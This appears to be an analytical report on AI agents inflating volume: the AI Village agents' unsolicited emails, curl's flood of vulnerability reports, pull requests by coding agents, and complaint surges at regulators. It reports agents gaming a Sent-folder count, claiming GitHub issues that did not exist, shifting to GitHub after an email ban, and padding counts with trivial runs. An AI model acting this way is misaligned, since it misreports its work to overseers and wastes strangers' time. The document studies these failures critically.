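Different checks would have caught different parts of the two campaigns:

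| Check | Autumn outreach | December thank-you emails |
|---|---|---|
| The message is in the Sent folder | Catches only emails that the agent never sent | Catches only emails that the agent never sent |
| The message did not bounce | Catches most of the failures, because most addresses were invented | Catches few or none |
| The claims in it are true | Catches most of the failures | Would pass the email to Pike |
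| The recipient confirmed that it was welcome | Catches nearly all | Catches nearly all |

The first row matters because an email to an invented address still appears in the sender's Sent folder, and the failure notice arrives separately. Law M alone would have passed most of the autumn messages. An existence check at the recipient's end would have rejected them, but it would still have passed the few dozen that arrived with false claims in them.

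In the autumn, the agents' emails to invented addresses did not reach the intended recipients, which spared them unwanted messages. By December the agents were finding real addresses and proving that they had sent each email. Both changes showed greater competence, but they also increased the number of strangers the agents reached.

### The ban and the argument about the experiment

On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and the operators added the rule to the agents' standing prompt. The agents stopped emailing and began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead. Thirty-seven minutes after the first message, Binksmith also ruled out pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments on GitHub. In response to the email ban, the agents had moved the same activity to GitHub, where a maintainer would again have had to read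 the result.

The agents spent the rest of the day on a guide to kindness based on consent and a web form where people could ask them for help. They requested approval to launch the form but had not received it when the day's run ended.

Binksmith defended the experiment in a reply that Willison published. The project tests how well agents do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, so they have to be able to deal with the outside world. Binksmith thought the time people lost to the emails would be "pretty minimal", but conceded that the rule should probably have come earlier, when the agents began emailing charities. Binksmith also called observing how agents approach open-ended goals "generally valuable and important", a remark that Hawking quotes with some scorn in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*.

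Willison objected that the emails took time from people who had nothing to do with the experiment. Agents will obviously make mistakes, but Willison faulted the choice to let them email strangers without human review, and thought that deciding to take up a stranger's time should remain "a uniquely human decision". Willison first thought a prompt was a weak safeguard compared with disabling the email accounts, but later accepted that some instruction was unavoidable, because an agent with a browser could sign up for a free account elsewhere.

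Binksmith is probably right that recipients lost little time, since a thank-you note takes seconds to read. But that estimate came from the side that did not receive the emails, and it omits how the recipients felt about them. The logs also have research value, as they are among the clearest public records of an agent checking the wrong thing. Most of that value did not depend on delivery, because the agents' choice of recipients, their drafts and how they measured success would have been visible even if a person had held back every email.

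The operators later adopted something close to this. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that by mid-2026, the agents had to submit the recipient and text of any outreach for approval before contacting people or posting on sites meant for people. A person approves a request only if the message should provide "substantial value to the human recipient". Binksmith says this is because agents often overestimated that value or did not consider it at all. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to contact AI agents outside the project.

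That second exemption still allowed the older problem of false reports. In March 2026 the operators asked the agents to contact outside AI agents. They opened more than 20 issues, or discussion threads, on other projects' GitHub pages, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026). But some of the issues they had reported opening did not exist, and they had to go through more than 30 claimed attempts to find the real ones. A check like Law M would have been useful there.

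### How much the case can carry

In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes the project's events as existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can happen but not how often. The project runs one copy of each model, with a memory that builds up over months, so a habit may come from the model itself or only from that copy's notes. The agents also read each other's messages, so a way of counting can spread through the group, as the claim about Heifer did.

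There was also no control group running the same agents on the same goal with a form that recorded an act only when a reply arrived. That would have tested whether Law M caused the mass emailing or merely failed to stop it. In the poverty campaign, the goal contained no count of acts, and the agents still wrote to every charity on their list. But the models and the task were partly different, so this comparison shows only that agents can send mass emails without a count target.

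No one trained the models on the number of verified acts. The December run is therefore evidence about instructions and record-keeping, not about what a model would learn from a reward based on the Sent folder. Opus 4.5 did keep trying to raise its counts in later months. Its profile describes it writing thousands of short "fragments" a day and then, under a goal of beating games, doing 75,000 automated arithmetic runs a day until Binksmith told it that these counted for almost nothing. This could be a trait of the model, or its own memory may have sustained the pattern.

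### Other agents that wrote to strangers

Other agents with measurable goals have sent similar emails. De Boer's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* describes a 2026 experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry, in which an agent called Cass had to sell mugs online or be deactivated. Cass emailed strangers, including the Science Museum, to try to make sales, but sold nothing. Fry measured sales, so the emails alone could not meet the goal.

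In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published the full text of two emails from self-described agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first agent wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet into $10. Its email described the barriers it had met online, such as puzzles meant to keep out bots, and ended by saying that it had no request to make. The email seems unlikely to have helped the agent earn the remaining $5.25. The agent also recorded that receiving servers had accepted six of its seven outgoing messages. Like Law M, this count does not show whether anyone read them. The second email reported a survey of sign-up forms containing traps for AI systems and did not state the agent's goal.

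Schneier called the emails "vaguely coherent". One commenter dismissed the text as word salad, while others found the first email's argument sound and wanted to see more. Agents may not have written the emails. When a commenter suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI.

An agent's emails can also be necessary and still make needless work for the people who receive them. The start-up Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, according to Brooks in *The barista is human*. After ordering the wrong things, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. The suppliers needed to know, but one correct message would have been enough. Mona also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit, with a sketch of a street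 it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, judged Mona's messages much worse than the email to Pike, because suppliers and police officers had to correct the agent's mistakes.

Sometimes the requester wants a large volume of email. The writer Robin Sloan noticed a sharp rise in promotional email that seemed to come from people asking agents to find 500 people and send each a customised message about a new project. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) considers these messages worse than ordinary mass mailings because they feign a personal connection. Sloan saw only the emails, so the prompt is a guess. If it is right, an agent that sends all 500 has done what its requester asked, and the harm falls on the recipients.

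Agents also write to strangers when nobody has set them a target. The blogger Janelle Shane received six emails from an agent within a minute, with no indication of its goal. In her AI Weirdness post *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?*, Shane argues that anyone who lets an agent contact people unsupervised risks harassing them. In a milder case, Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, gave an agent web access, a memory and a limited budget, and let it decide what to do. It wrote to three researchers, including the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin, about Shevlin's recent paper on AI consciousness.

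Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that Shevlin found the email sophisticated and replied. The agent could not read the reply, perhaps because of an error, so it never learned that one of its three emails had been welcome.

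## The value and burden of automated vulnerability reports and code contributions

Most people who received the AI Village's emails never replied, so it is hard to tell how many minded. Open-source projects provide a better record of how recipients respond, because their maintainers have to decide what to do with each bug report or code change from outsiders, and many of those decisions are public.

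The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its developers estimate that it has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, regularly publishes how many security reports the project gets and how many describe real vulnerabilities. Between 2025 and late 2026, the project's main problem changed from false reports to an overwhelming number of true ones. A growing share of these described flaws that would probably never have harmed anyone.

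### False reports and the end of the bounty

For six years curl ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders from $500 for finding a low-severity vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one. In a talk reported in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had dropped from one in six to one in 20 or 30. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 5% by July 2025.

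One false report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol. It named a function that did not exist in curl and included fake debugger output. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

The bounty paid only for flaws that the curl team confirmed, which protected the bounty money but not the maintainers' time. False reports earned nothing, but people kept sending them because trying took so little effort. If one report in 25 succeeded and earned the minimum reward, the average report was worth $20 to its sender. A careless sender's odds were presumably worse, but asking a chatbot to find a vulnerability takes minutes, and the curl team did the checking.

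Stenberg tried milder measures first. The submission form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, though public shaming helped a little. The project stopped the bounty at the end of January 2026.

### More reports, and more of them true

In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that by April 15–16% of reports were again identifying real vulnerabilities, and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. Among those that did not identify vulnerabilities, more than before identified real bugs.

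The team's workload grew even though a larger share of the reports were real. At the 2025 low, about 5 of every 100 reports were real. The team now received 200 reports in the time 100 had taken to arrive, and about 31 of them were real. In that time it had to reject about 169 reports instead of 95, and fix about six times as many vulnerabilities.

A real vulnerability also takes longer to deal with than a false one. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg lists the steps: verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, write a detailed public advisory and discuss everything with the reporter. One Thursday in May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg compared that to two months' worth of reports two years earlier. By the end of the month he was spending almost all his days on vulnerability reports.

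Stenberg said the reports did some good, because each real problem led to a fix. But every vulnerability found in the previous few years had been low or medium severity. The project had last published a high-severity one in October 2023.

### What a working reproducer proves

A reproducer is a script or small program that triggers a flaw on the maintainer's machine. It is the closest thing security reporting has to an outcome check, because the team can run it and see whether curl fails. Asking for one is a good defence against made-up vulnerabilities like the HTTP/3 attack. In a guide for reporters, Stenberg asks for a reproducer with every report, partly because the maintainers otherwise have to write one to test the fix.

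A reproducer proves that some sequence of actions makes the program misbehave, but not that anyone performs that sequence, that an attacker could trigger it, or that much harm would follow. The behaviour may not even be a fault, since curl's documentation may already warn about it. Stenberg describes a trend of AI models finding "crazy sequences or option combinations" that nobody is likely to use. In other cases the unexpected result occurs every time, so a developer whose code triggered it would notice at once.

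In one disputed case from late 2025, a reporter found that curl could wrongly accept a website's security certificate if the site's name began with a dot. The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so an attack would work only if the victim's computer settings had a special entry, or something similar, and the attacker controlled a server matching that entry. The bug was real, and the curl team fixed it in December and added tests to stop it from returning.

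The reporter also wanted a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. When curl refused, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the catalogue. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and ruled in curl's favour in June 2026.

Stenberg's case against issuing a CVE rests on what happens after one appears. Security teams around the world see the entry and have to check and update their systems. Suppose a flaw affects *N* installations, each with a chance *p* of ever meeting the conditions that trigger it, and does harm *h* when that happens. If the announcement makes the owner of each installation spend *u* on updating, and the maintainers spend *m* on the report, the net benefit is

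*N* · (*p* · *h* − *u*) − *m*.

A reproducer shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how large *p* is, and often little about *h*. A large *N* doesn't make a trivial finding worthwhile either, because it multiplies the burden of updating along with the benefit. But if the fix goes out in the next ordinary release without a security alert, *u* is close to zero, and even a small *p* · *h* may justify the fix. The curl project did roughly this with the dotted-name bug, which it fixed but declined to announce as a vulnerability.

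### The pause, the severe flaw and two AI scans

In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. The project paused reports because of exhaustion, not because the findings were trivial. Customers with paid support contracts kept their normal service.

Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The maintainers had caught up on proposed features and on parts of the code they had neglected. No company bought a support contract to cover the break, which he took as a sign that commercial users were not worried. He did not yet know whether the pause had helped attackers, but said he would be surprised if it had.

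On 15 September, six weeks after reports resumed, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much more serious flaw that the company's OSS Scanner had found. During an upload, a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released, and possibly run the server's code on the victim's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six. Stenberg noted that curl had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021.

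This flaw, too, needed an unlikely combination of conditions. The upload had to be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker had to know the victim's processor type, and the program had to allocate memory in a particular pattern. Stenberg thought a crash was the most likely result of an attack. Here *p* is small but *h* is very large, so a rule against far-fetched findings might have excluded one of the worst flaws in curl's recent history.

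The flood of reports continued, and on 26 October the project changed its policy again. Reporters must now submit flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, and only more serious ones stay private. Over 90% of submissions in the previous few years had quickly proved to be below high severity. Stenberg expected the work per report to stay the same but hoped that more people would share it. The drawback is that attackers learn of minor flaws before a fixed version is out. The project had considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but a reporter could then appeal and get a CVE from someone else. Stenberg said he would, however, try harder to decline findings that hurt no users.

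Two AI scans earlier in the year had mostly found problems that were not vulnerabilities. In May the project received a report made with Anthropic's Mythos model, after Stenberg accepted an offer to have someone with access run the model on curl. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week's work on the code, apparently using OpenAI's models, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026.

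| Scan | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 ordinary bug, 3 documented behaviours |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 | Bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives |

The Mythos scan looks much more successful if an operator scores it on real defects rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed only one of the five vulnerabilities it claimed, but the report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives. Neither count measures the benefit to users. Still, unlike the recipients of an unsolicited thank-you note, the maintainers had agreed to the scan, and Stenberg said the report was making curl better.

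### Several changes at once

The dates don't allow us to conclude that ending the bounty got rid of the false reports. The bounty ended at the end of January, and at the same time curl moved its security reports from the platform HackerOne to GitHub. It moved them back on 1 March, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026). Stenberg dates the improvement in the reports' quality to March, and AI models were getting better throughout this period.

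Some evidence weighs against the bounty explanation. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that, based on early data, ending the bounty might not make much difference. At his talk, an audience member whose project had never offered a bounty described a 600% increase in such reports. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects were seeing more and better reports, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said yes. The poll was informal, but most of those projects had not made curl's particular changes, so better tools are the more likely cause.

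The confirmed share is also hard to compare over time, because the standard for confirming a vulnerability can change. The people who set that standard also have to do the resulting work, and Stenberg's plan in October to decline more findings could lower the share even if the reports stayed the same. MITRE's ruling on the dotted name supports their judgement, but only in one case.

### Pull requests by coding agents

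Code contributions provide much larger samples. Maintainers accept a pull request by merging the change into the project, so the merge rate already serves as an acceptance rate. It is often high for coding agents.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents and found that maintainers had merged 71.5%. OpenAI's Codex supplied 65% of the sample and had a merge rate of 82.6%. The other four agents had a combined merge rate of about 51%, with GitHub's Copilot lowest at 43%. Documentation changes were merged most often, at 84%. In a sample of the same size, *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that the median time to a decision was at most an hour for Codex's requests, 9 hours for those of the agent Devin and 13 hours for Copilot's.

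A quick merge may mean that the person who accepted the change had asked for it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request by Devin whose text names someone at the company behind the project as the requester. Two maintainers looked at it, and one merged it 1.1 hours after it opened. Nobody reported re-running the test behind its claim of an 85-fold speed-up. Requested changes like this one differ from changes that strangers send unasked, so a merge rate that combines them is a poor measure of either kind.

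The pull requests that maintainers label as "AI slop" are at the other extreme. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for titles and labels of this kind. They found 1,786 requests in 76 projects, with 42% of the requests in just two projects. The monthly number rose from a handful in early 2025 to more than 300 by May 2026. Maintainers had merged 11 requests (0.6%) and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. The merge rate is low partly because the sample contains only requests that someone had already marked as slop. The total is a lower bound, since many projects use other words or no label.

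Some of the reasons maintainers gave were faults that a program could detect, such as build failures in 42 requests. Many more depended on knowledge of the project. Maintainers called 92 requests pointless, for example because they changed formatting or edited code the project had already abandoned. Another 76 duplicated a request that was still open. A further 46 were speculative, either fixing a problem that could not occur in practice or adding a feature nobody had discussed. These resemble curl's option combinations. For 117 requests, maintainers said only that they looked like AI, and for 439 they gave no explanation, so nobody can check those decisions. Some of the code they dismissed may have been good, or written by a human beginner.

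Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to an existing issue in the project's tracker, so they would have passed an outcome check that required a real pull request tied to a real issue.

Other studies found duplicates too. According to a summary in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Ehsani and colleagues annotated rejected agent requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or their builds or tests failed. Reviewers are often silent, which makes this research slow. For *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), Alam, Mondal and Roy spent about 100 hours working out why 326 requests had failed, or about 18 minutes each.

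### What a merge leaves open

The merge rate has the same weakness as curl's confirmed share, because it depends on what maintainers notice. Qi and colleagues tested this with 1,262 pull requests in which agents claimed to make software faster. Projects had merged 57% of the closed requests. The researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the claimed speedup, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs the tests did not cover.

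The sample was only thirty fixes, all of which came with a change to the tests, but it is direct evidence that a recipient can accept an effect without getting the benefit. Having tests did not make acceptance more likely. Acceptance was associated with the agent's history in the project. The merge rate was 31–37% for agents with little record there and 70% for those with a good one. This kind of trust saves reviewers time, but it also means they check less.

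It is less certain how much time agents' pull requests take to review. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found a median time to merge of 1.23 hours for pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code and 1.04 hours for human ones, not a significant difference. Time to merge is a poor measure of effort, though, because a request can sit unread for a day and then take a minute to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

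Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code. Respondents wanted a change of limited scope, an explanation that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. Most of their objections were about these things rather than AI itself. When they are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, so a change that the agent produced quickly creates more work for the reviewer.

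Afroz and colleagues looked for the effect across 294 widely used projects with more than 2 million pull requests and issues. They used earlier trends to predict what would have happened without the spread of AI tools in 2025, then compared the prediction with what did happen. The number of pull requests rose, and the merge rate for people who contributed only once fell 18.18% below the prediction. Other changes in 2025 could have contributed to these differences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. Still, one-time contributors had a harder time getting their work merged, whether or not they used AI.

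### Rewards for volume

In the forum posts, blogs and mailing lists that Afroz and colleagues collected, maintainers often blamed the job market when strangers sent their projects unneeded changes. Job applicants want a GitHub profile full of visible activity, and one commenter described the incentive as "push code fast, get PRs merged, pad the resume". Others mentioned bounties, or attackers who build up a respectable history before slipping harmful code into a project.

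This testimony comes from people who receive the requests and can see them, but not the motives behind them. The number of requests per author only partly fits the idea that people are trying to reach a target count. Raskin and colleagues found 1,074 authors behind the flagged requests, most of whom had submitted only one, although one had submitted 52. A person may need only one merged change for a job application, so a thousand people with even that modest target can fill a queue.

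### How projects have restricted contributions

Some projects now refuse to spend time on explanations. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) quotes policies from the database rqlite, which lets maintainers close apparent slop without comment, and the data-processing system Apache Flink, which closes unrefined AI requests without review. The website builder Docusaurus asks contributors to get approval before they start. Kilo Code, a coding tool, allows each contributor three open requests at a time. PocketBase, a small database server, temporarily accepted requests only from existing collaborators.

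Outright bans seem to be in the minority. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI help, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Disclosure is hard to enforce, as curl's form had already shown. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, contributors declared AI use at the start in 13.9% of the flagged requests, and in another 1.6% when a maintainer asked.

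Several projects use bots to require evidence from contributors. Refined GitHub, for example, automatically closes pull requests that contain no proof of testing, such as a screenshot. This makes careless contributions take more effort, but it is another check that a change works, so a pointless change can still pass. The evidence may also need checking, since Afroz and colleagues collected a complaint about AI-generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist.

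Closing requests unread saves the most time, but it also loses the most information. Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected speed-ups whose descriptions reported a measurement and confirmed 6 of them, although this was a small pilot with three runs of each. Afroz and colleagues are more concerned about the effect on people. Open-source projects recruit future maintainers from their first-time contributors, so a project that shuts out strangers to protect its current reviewers may later have fewer reviewers.

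## Telling inflated volume from real demand in tickets, complaints and sales email

Courts and regulators often have a legal duty to process every claim they receive, whereas an open-source maintainer can close a contribution unread. When claims increase, courts and regulators need to know whether the extra ones are worthless or come from people who would once have given up. They can't tell from the count, because easier filing increases both kinds.

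Suppose two tenants each have a grievance against their landlord. The first has a 90% chance of winning £40, worth £36 on average. The second has a 5% chance of winning £1,200, worth £60. If filing a complaint costs £70 in time and trouble, neither tenant files. If a chatbot cuts that cost to £5, both do. The number of complaints rises by two, but only the first tenant's is probably valid, and the second's will probably fail.

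Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) apply the same reasoning to public services in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They cite an older example from Boston, where reports to the city rose by 33% after it introduced an app for requesting municipal services. Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* describes two tenants who could not afford lawyers and won their appeal using AI legal software. High costs might otherwise have kept their valid claim out of court.

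Several measures help to separate clutter from valid claims, though each has a weakness:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share upheld | Whether the extra cases have merit | A change of standard, or more early settlements |
| Duplicates | Copies of a request already in the queue | Software that rewords each copy |
| Reopened cases | Whether the first answer solved the problem | People or agents who refile after a fair refusal |
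| Handling time | How much work each case takes | Staff who rush or send stock replies |
| Backlog | Whether the service is keeping up | Passing cases on to someone else |

A falling share upheld does not by itself mean that the new cases are worthless. If a service upheld a share *u*₁ of *n*₁ cases in one year and *u*₂ of *n*₂ in the next, the share upheld among the additional cases is roughly

(*u*₂*n*₂ − *u*₁*n*₁) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁).

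This assumes that the service would have upheld the same share of the original cases in both years.

### US complaints about credit reports

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator that fined Wells Fargo, forwards consumers' complaints to companies, which then report whether they gave any relief. Relief is usually non-monetary, such as correcting a credit report. The 2024 figures below come from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from the 2026 report. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

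| | 2024 | 2025 | Additional complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to companies | 2.83 million | 5.98 million | 3.15 million |
| Share closed with non-monetary relief | 48% | 37% | about 27% |
| Number closed with non-monetary relief | about 1.36 million | about 2.21 million | about 0.85 million |

The share of complaints that ended in relief fell by 11 percentage points, but the number rose by about 850,000. The additional complaints were weaker on average, but many still led a company to change something.

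Relief is a looser measure than a ruling because companies categorize their own responses. The CFPB's reviews suggest that they generally do so correctly. Their most common error is to record a complaint as closed with only an explanation when the consumer got relief.

The companies may also be partly responsible for the fall. Credit-card complaints rose by only about 24%, yet the share that ended in relief of any kind fell from about 38% to 31%. Companies may have felt less pressure from a weakened regulator. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) describes a stop-work order at the bureau, an attempt to fire nearly all its staff and a reported backlog of 16,000 complaints.

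Companies also returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, and one national credit bureau made more than 90% of those returns. Either that bureau received nearly all the fraud or it applied the label far more readily than its competitors. If every complaint it returned for this reason had ended in relief instead, the overall share would have been about 7 points higher, so its decisions can't explain the whole fall.

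Companies reported another 302,200 complaints as duplicates, which the CFPB leaves out of its totals. The real number of copies could be higher, because a chatbot can word the same complaint differently each time. That would defeat the software that credit bureaus use, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, to reject batches of complaints with shared phrases. The article also says the CFPB has acknowledged that the bureaus need to work out how to respond when consumers draft complaints with tools such as ChatGPT.

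Repeat complaints are also hard to count. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) compares what consumers and the three national credit bureaus say about earlier disputes. About 90% of consumers said they had already disputed the problem with the bureau. Experian confirmed this at least as often as consumers reported it, but Equifax confirmed it in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Differences this large probably come more from the bureaus' record-keeping than from their customers' behavior.

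When the CFPB compiled its 2025 figures, only 0.03% of complaints were waiting for it to act. It forwards nearly all complaints to companies within a day, so any queue builds up there. By mid-2025, each of the three credit bureaus was taking more than 50 days on average to respond.

In its 2026 report, the CFPB partly attributes the growth to language models and agents that let "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints, but it doesn't estimate how many complaints involved AI. Complaints had already risen from about 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The CFPB also attributes the growth to credit repair firms, social media personalities who give credit advice, and people who file repeatedly or complain about several companies at once, among other causes.

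### Two British ombudsmen

The Housing Ombudsman investigates complaints against social landlords in England and decides whether they were at fault, so its figures are a better guide to merit than the CFPB's. Preddy (2026), in *Housing Ombudsman's Annual Complaints Review finds landlords resolving more issues before they escalate*, reports that it made 8,783 decisions in 2025–26, more than in the year before, while the share upheld fell from 71% to 62%.

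Part of this fall occurred because the ombudsman now examines how the landlord handled the formal complaint in every full investigation, even if the tenant did not object to the handling. Without that change, the share upheld would have fallen from 68% to 65%.

Even the remaining fall doesn't mean that tenants' problems were less real. Findings of "reasonable redress", where the landlord had already offered a fair remedy, rose from 13% to 20%. The Housing Ombudsman's *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25* recorded an earlier rise in these findings, of over 800 from the previous year. The share of findings in which something had gone wrong, which combines reasonable redress with upheld complaints, barely moved, from 84% to 82%.

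Average compensation per upheld case fell from £947 to £703. This could be because easier filing brought in smaller valid claims, or because landlords dealt with problems earlier. Preddy does not mention AI, so the figures help show how to read an uphold rate but are little evidence of what agents have done.

The Property Ombudsman received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, lists AI drafting tools, greater awareness of consumer rights and housing reform among the causes. Loc doesn't say how much each contributed, so the data don't justify the headline's emphasis on AI.

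### The study of government flooding

Schmitz and colleagues looked for similar surges across many countries. They use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents increase the volume or complexity of requests to a government service enough to strain it substantially. They define agents broadly, including ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

They distinguish more requests, which they call quantitative flooding, from more complex ones, which they call qualitative flooding. A service can have both.

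The team covered 13 areas of government in 12 countries. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Other model calls researched each candidate and criticised the result, and a person made the final decision. A case had to meet three conditions:

- there was a plausible way for AI to make requests cheaper;
- there was evidence that demand had changed;
- an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

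This left 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials linked 58 of them to AI, and only outside sources linked the other 26. For example, officials largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases at some German social courts in 2025.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many independent sources to have made the same mistake, but the sources may not be independent. Officials in different countries read similar news about AI, and an overstretched service has a reason to prefer an outside cause. The CFPB's claim shows how easily a regulator can blame AI without giving figures.

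The researchers make no claim about how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. They searched only for positive cases, just 25 of the 84 cases have yearly volume figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. The study is good evidence that many public bodies believe they have this problem.

In 87% of cases, a person asked a model to write a legal claim, objection or information request, then submitted it by hand. The study found no sign yet of agents that navigate government websites on their own. This may be partly because officials can spot a long AI-written letter but not a form that an agent filled in.

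Requests became more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, so counting requests would miss much of the extra work. One German social court case included letters of more than 4,000 pages, and there was no evidence that claimants there had become more likely to win.

### Which services are most exposed

The study's risk matrix separates the likelihood of flooding from the damage it would do. Five factors affect likelihood: what agents can do, how many people have access to them, how easily software can use the service, how much effort a request used to take, and how much the applicant stands to gain.

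Severity depends partly on how well the service copes with extra work. Standard data formats and digital identity checks help because they let software process some cases without staff. Severity also depends on the government's options, which are narrower if the law requires a response to every request, if each successful claim is expensive, or if the budget assumes that many eligible people will never apply.

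Court claims are vulnerable to inflated volume. They can be worth a lot of money, and agents can now do the legal writing that used to deter people. A court still has to deal with each claim. The limit of one tax return per person a year caps how many returns agents can add, although agents can still help people who once thought a return was not worth the trouble.

The matrix draws on the cases, past surges and theory. The researchers did not sort the 84 cases into it or test whether it predicts flooding, so it works better as a checklist than as a forecast.

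### Why fees work quickly and whom they exclude

Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. They introduced AI tools for their own staff in 21 cases, made the service harder to use in 14 and changed it slightly in 13. Japanese authorities, for instance, blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests.

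Fees and similar barriers are the fastest response, because a service that already takes payments can raise its fees immediately. Redesigning a service can take years and may require new laws. Based on earlier surges, Schmitz and colleagues expect such barriers to stop most floods of submissions, though they did not measure whether the responses in their own cases worked. Fees do little to prevent very long submissions or organised campaigns with money to spend.

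The main objection is that a fee also keeps out people with valid claims, especially poorer people. For the two tenants, a £40 fee brings the total cost of each complaint to £45. The first tenant has the stronger claim, with a 90% chance of being right about £40, but drops out. The second still files, because a 5% chance of £1,200 is worth £60.

A charge for failed claims, which the study also lists, would separate these two tenants better. If the charge were £60, the first tenant would expect to pay about £11, including the cost of writing, and would file, while the second would expect to pay £62 and would not file. But a person with no savings may not be able to risk £60 even on a strong claim.

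The CFPB has chosen a procedural barrier, now directing people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the regulator. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* also lists stronger identity protections. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, in comments published by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, called the dispute-first step an apparent "effort to stifle complaints" and argued that consumers have a right to choose where to complain first. The relief figures give her objection some weight, because a barrier that stopped all the growth in 2025 would also have stopped roughly 850,000 complaints that ended in relief.

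Schmitz and colleagues recommend preparing before a surge arrives. A government can find out which of its services are most exposed, add digital identity checks to those, and establish which responses the law allows. Identity checks let it limit how many requests each person files without charging a fee, but they don't stop someone from sending a 4,000-page letter.

### Support tickets as a target

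Companies often judge help desk staff or software by the number of tickets they open, close or deflect. A request is deflected when a help page or chatbot handles it before it reaches staff. Each of these counts can rise without anyone getting better help.

A target for opened tickets rewards useless ones, as the example of the agent with 60 minutes showed. A target for closed tickets can reward poor repairs. A technician who clears the same paper jam three times closes three tickets, while a technician who replaces the worn roller on the first visit closes only one.

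Deflection is harder to interpret because it counts people who don't contact the desk as successes. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about the printer and 40 then contact the desk. The chatbot has deflected 60 requests, but it may have helped only 35 of those people while the other 25 gave up. The operator could find some of the 25 by checking whether any of the 60 contacted the company again through another channel, or by asking a sample of the 60 whether they solved the problem.

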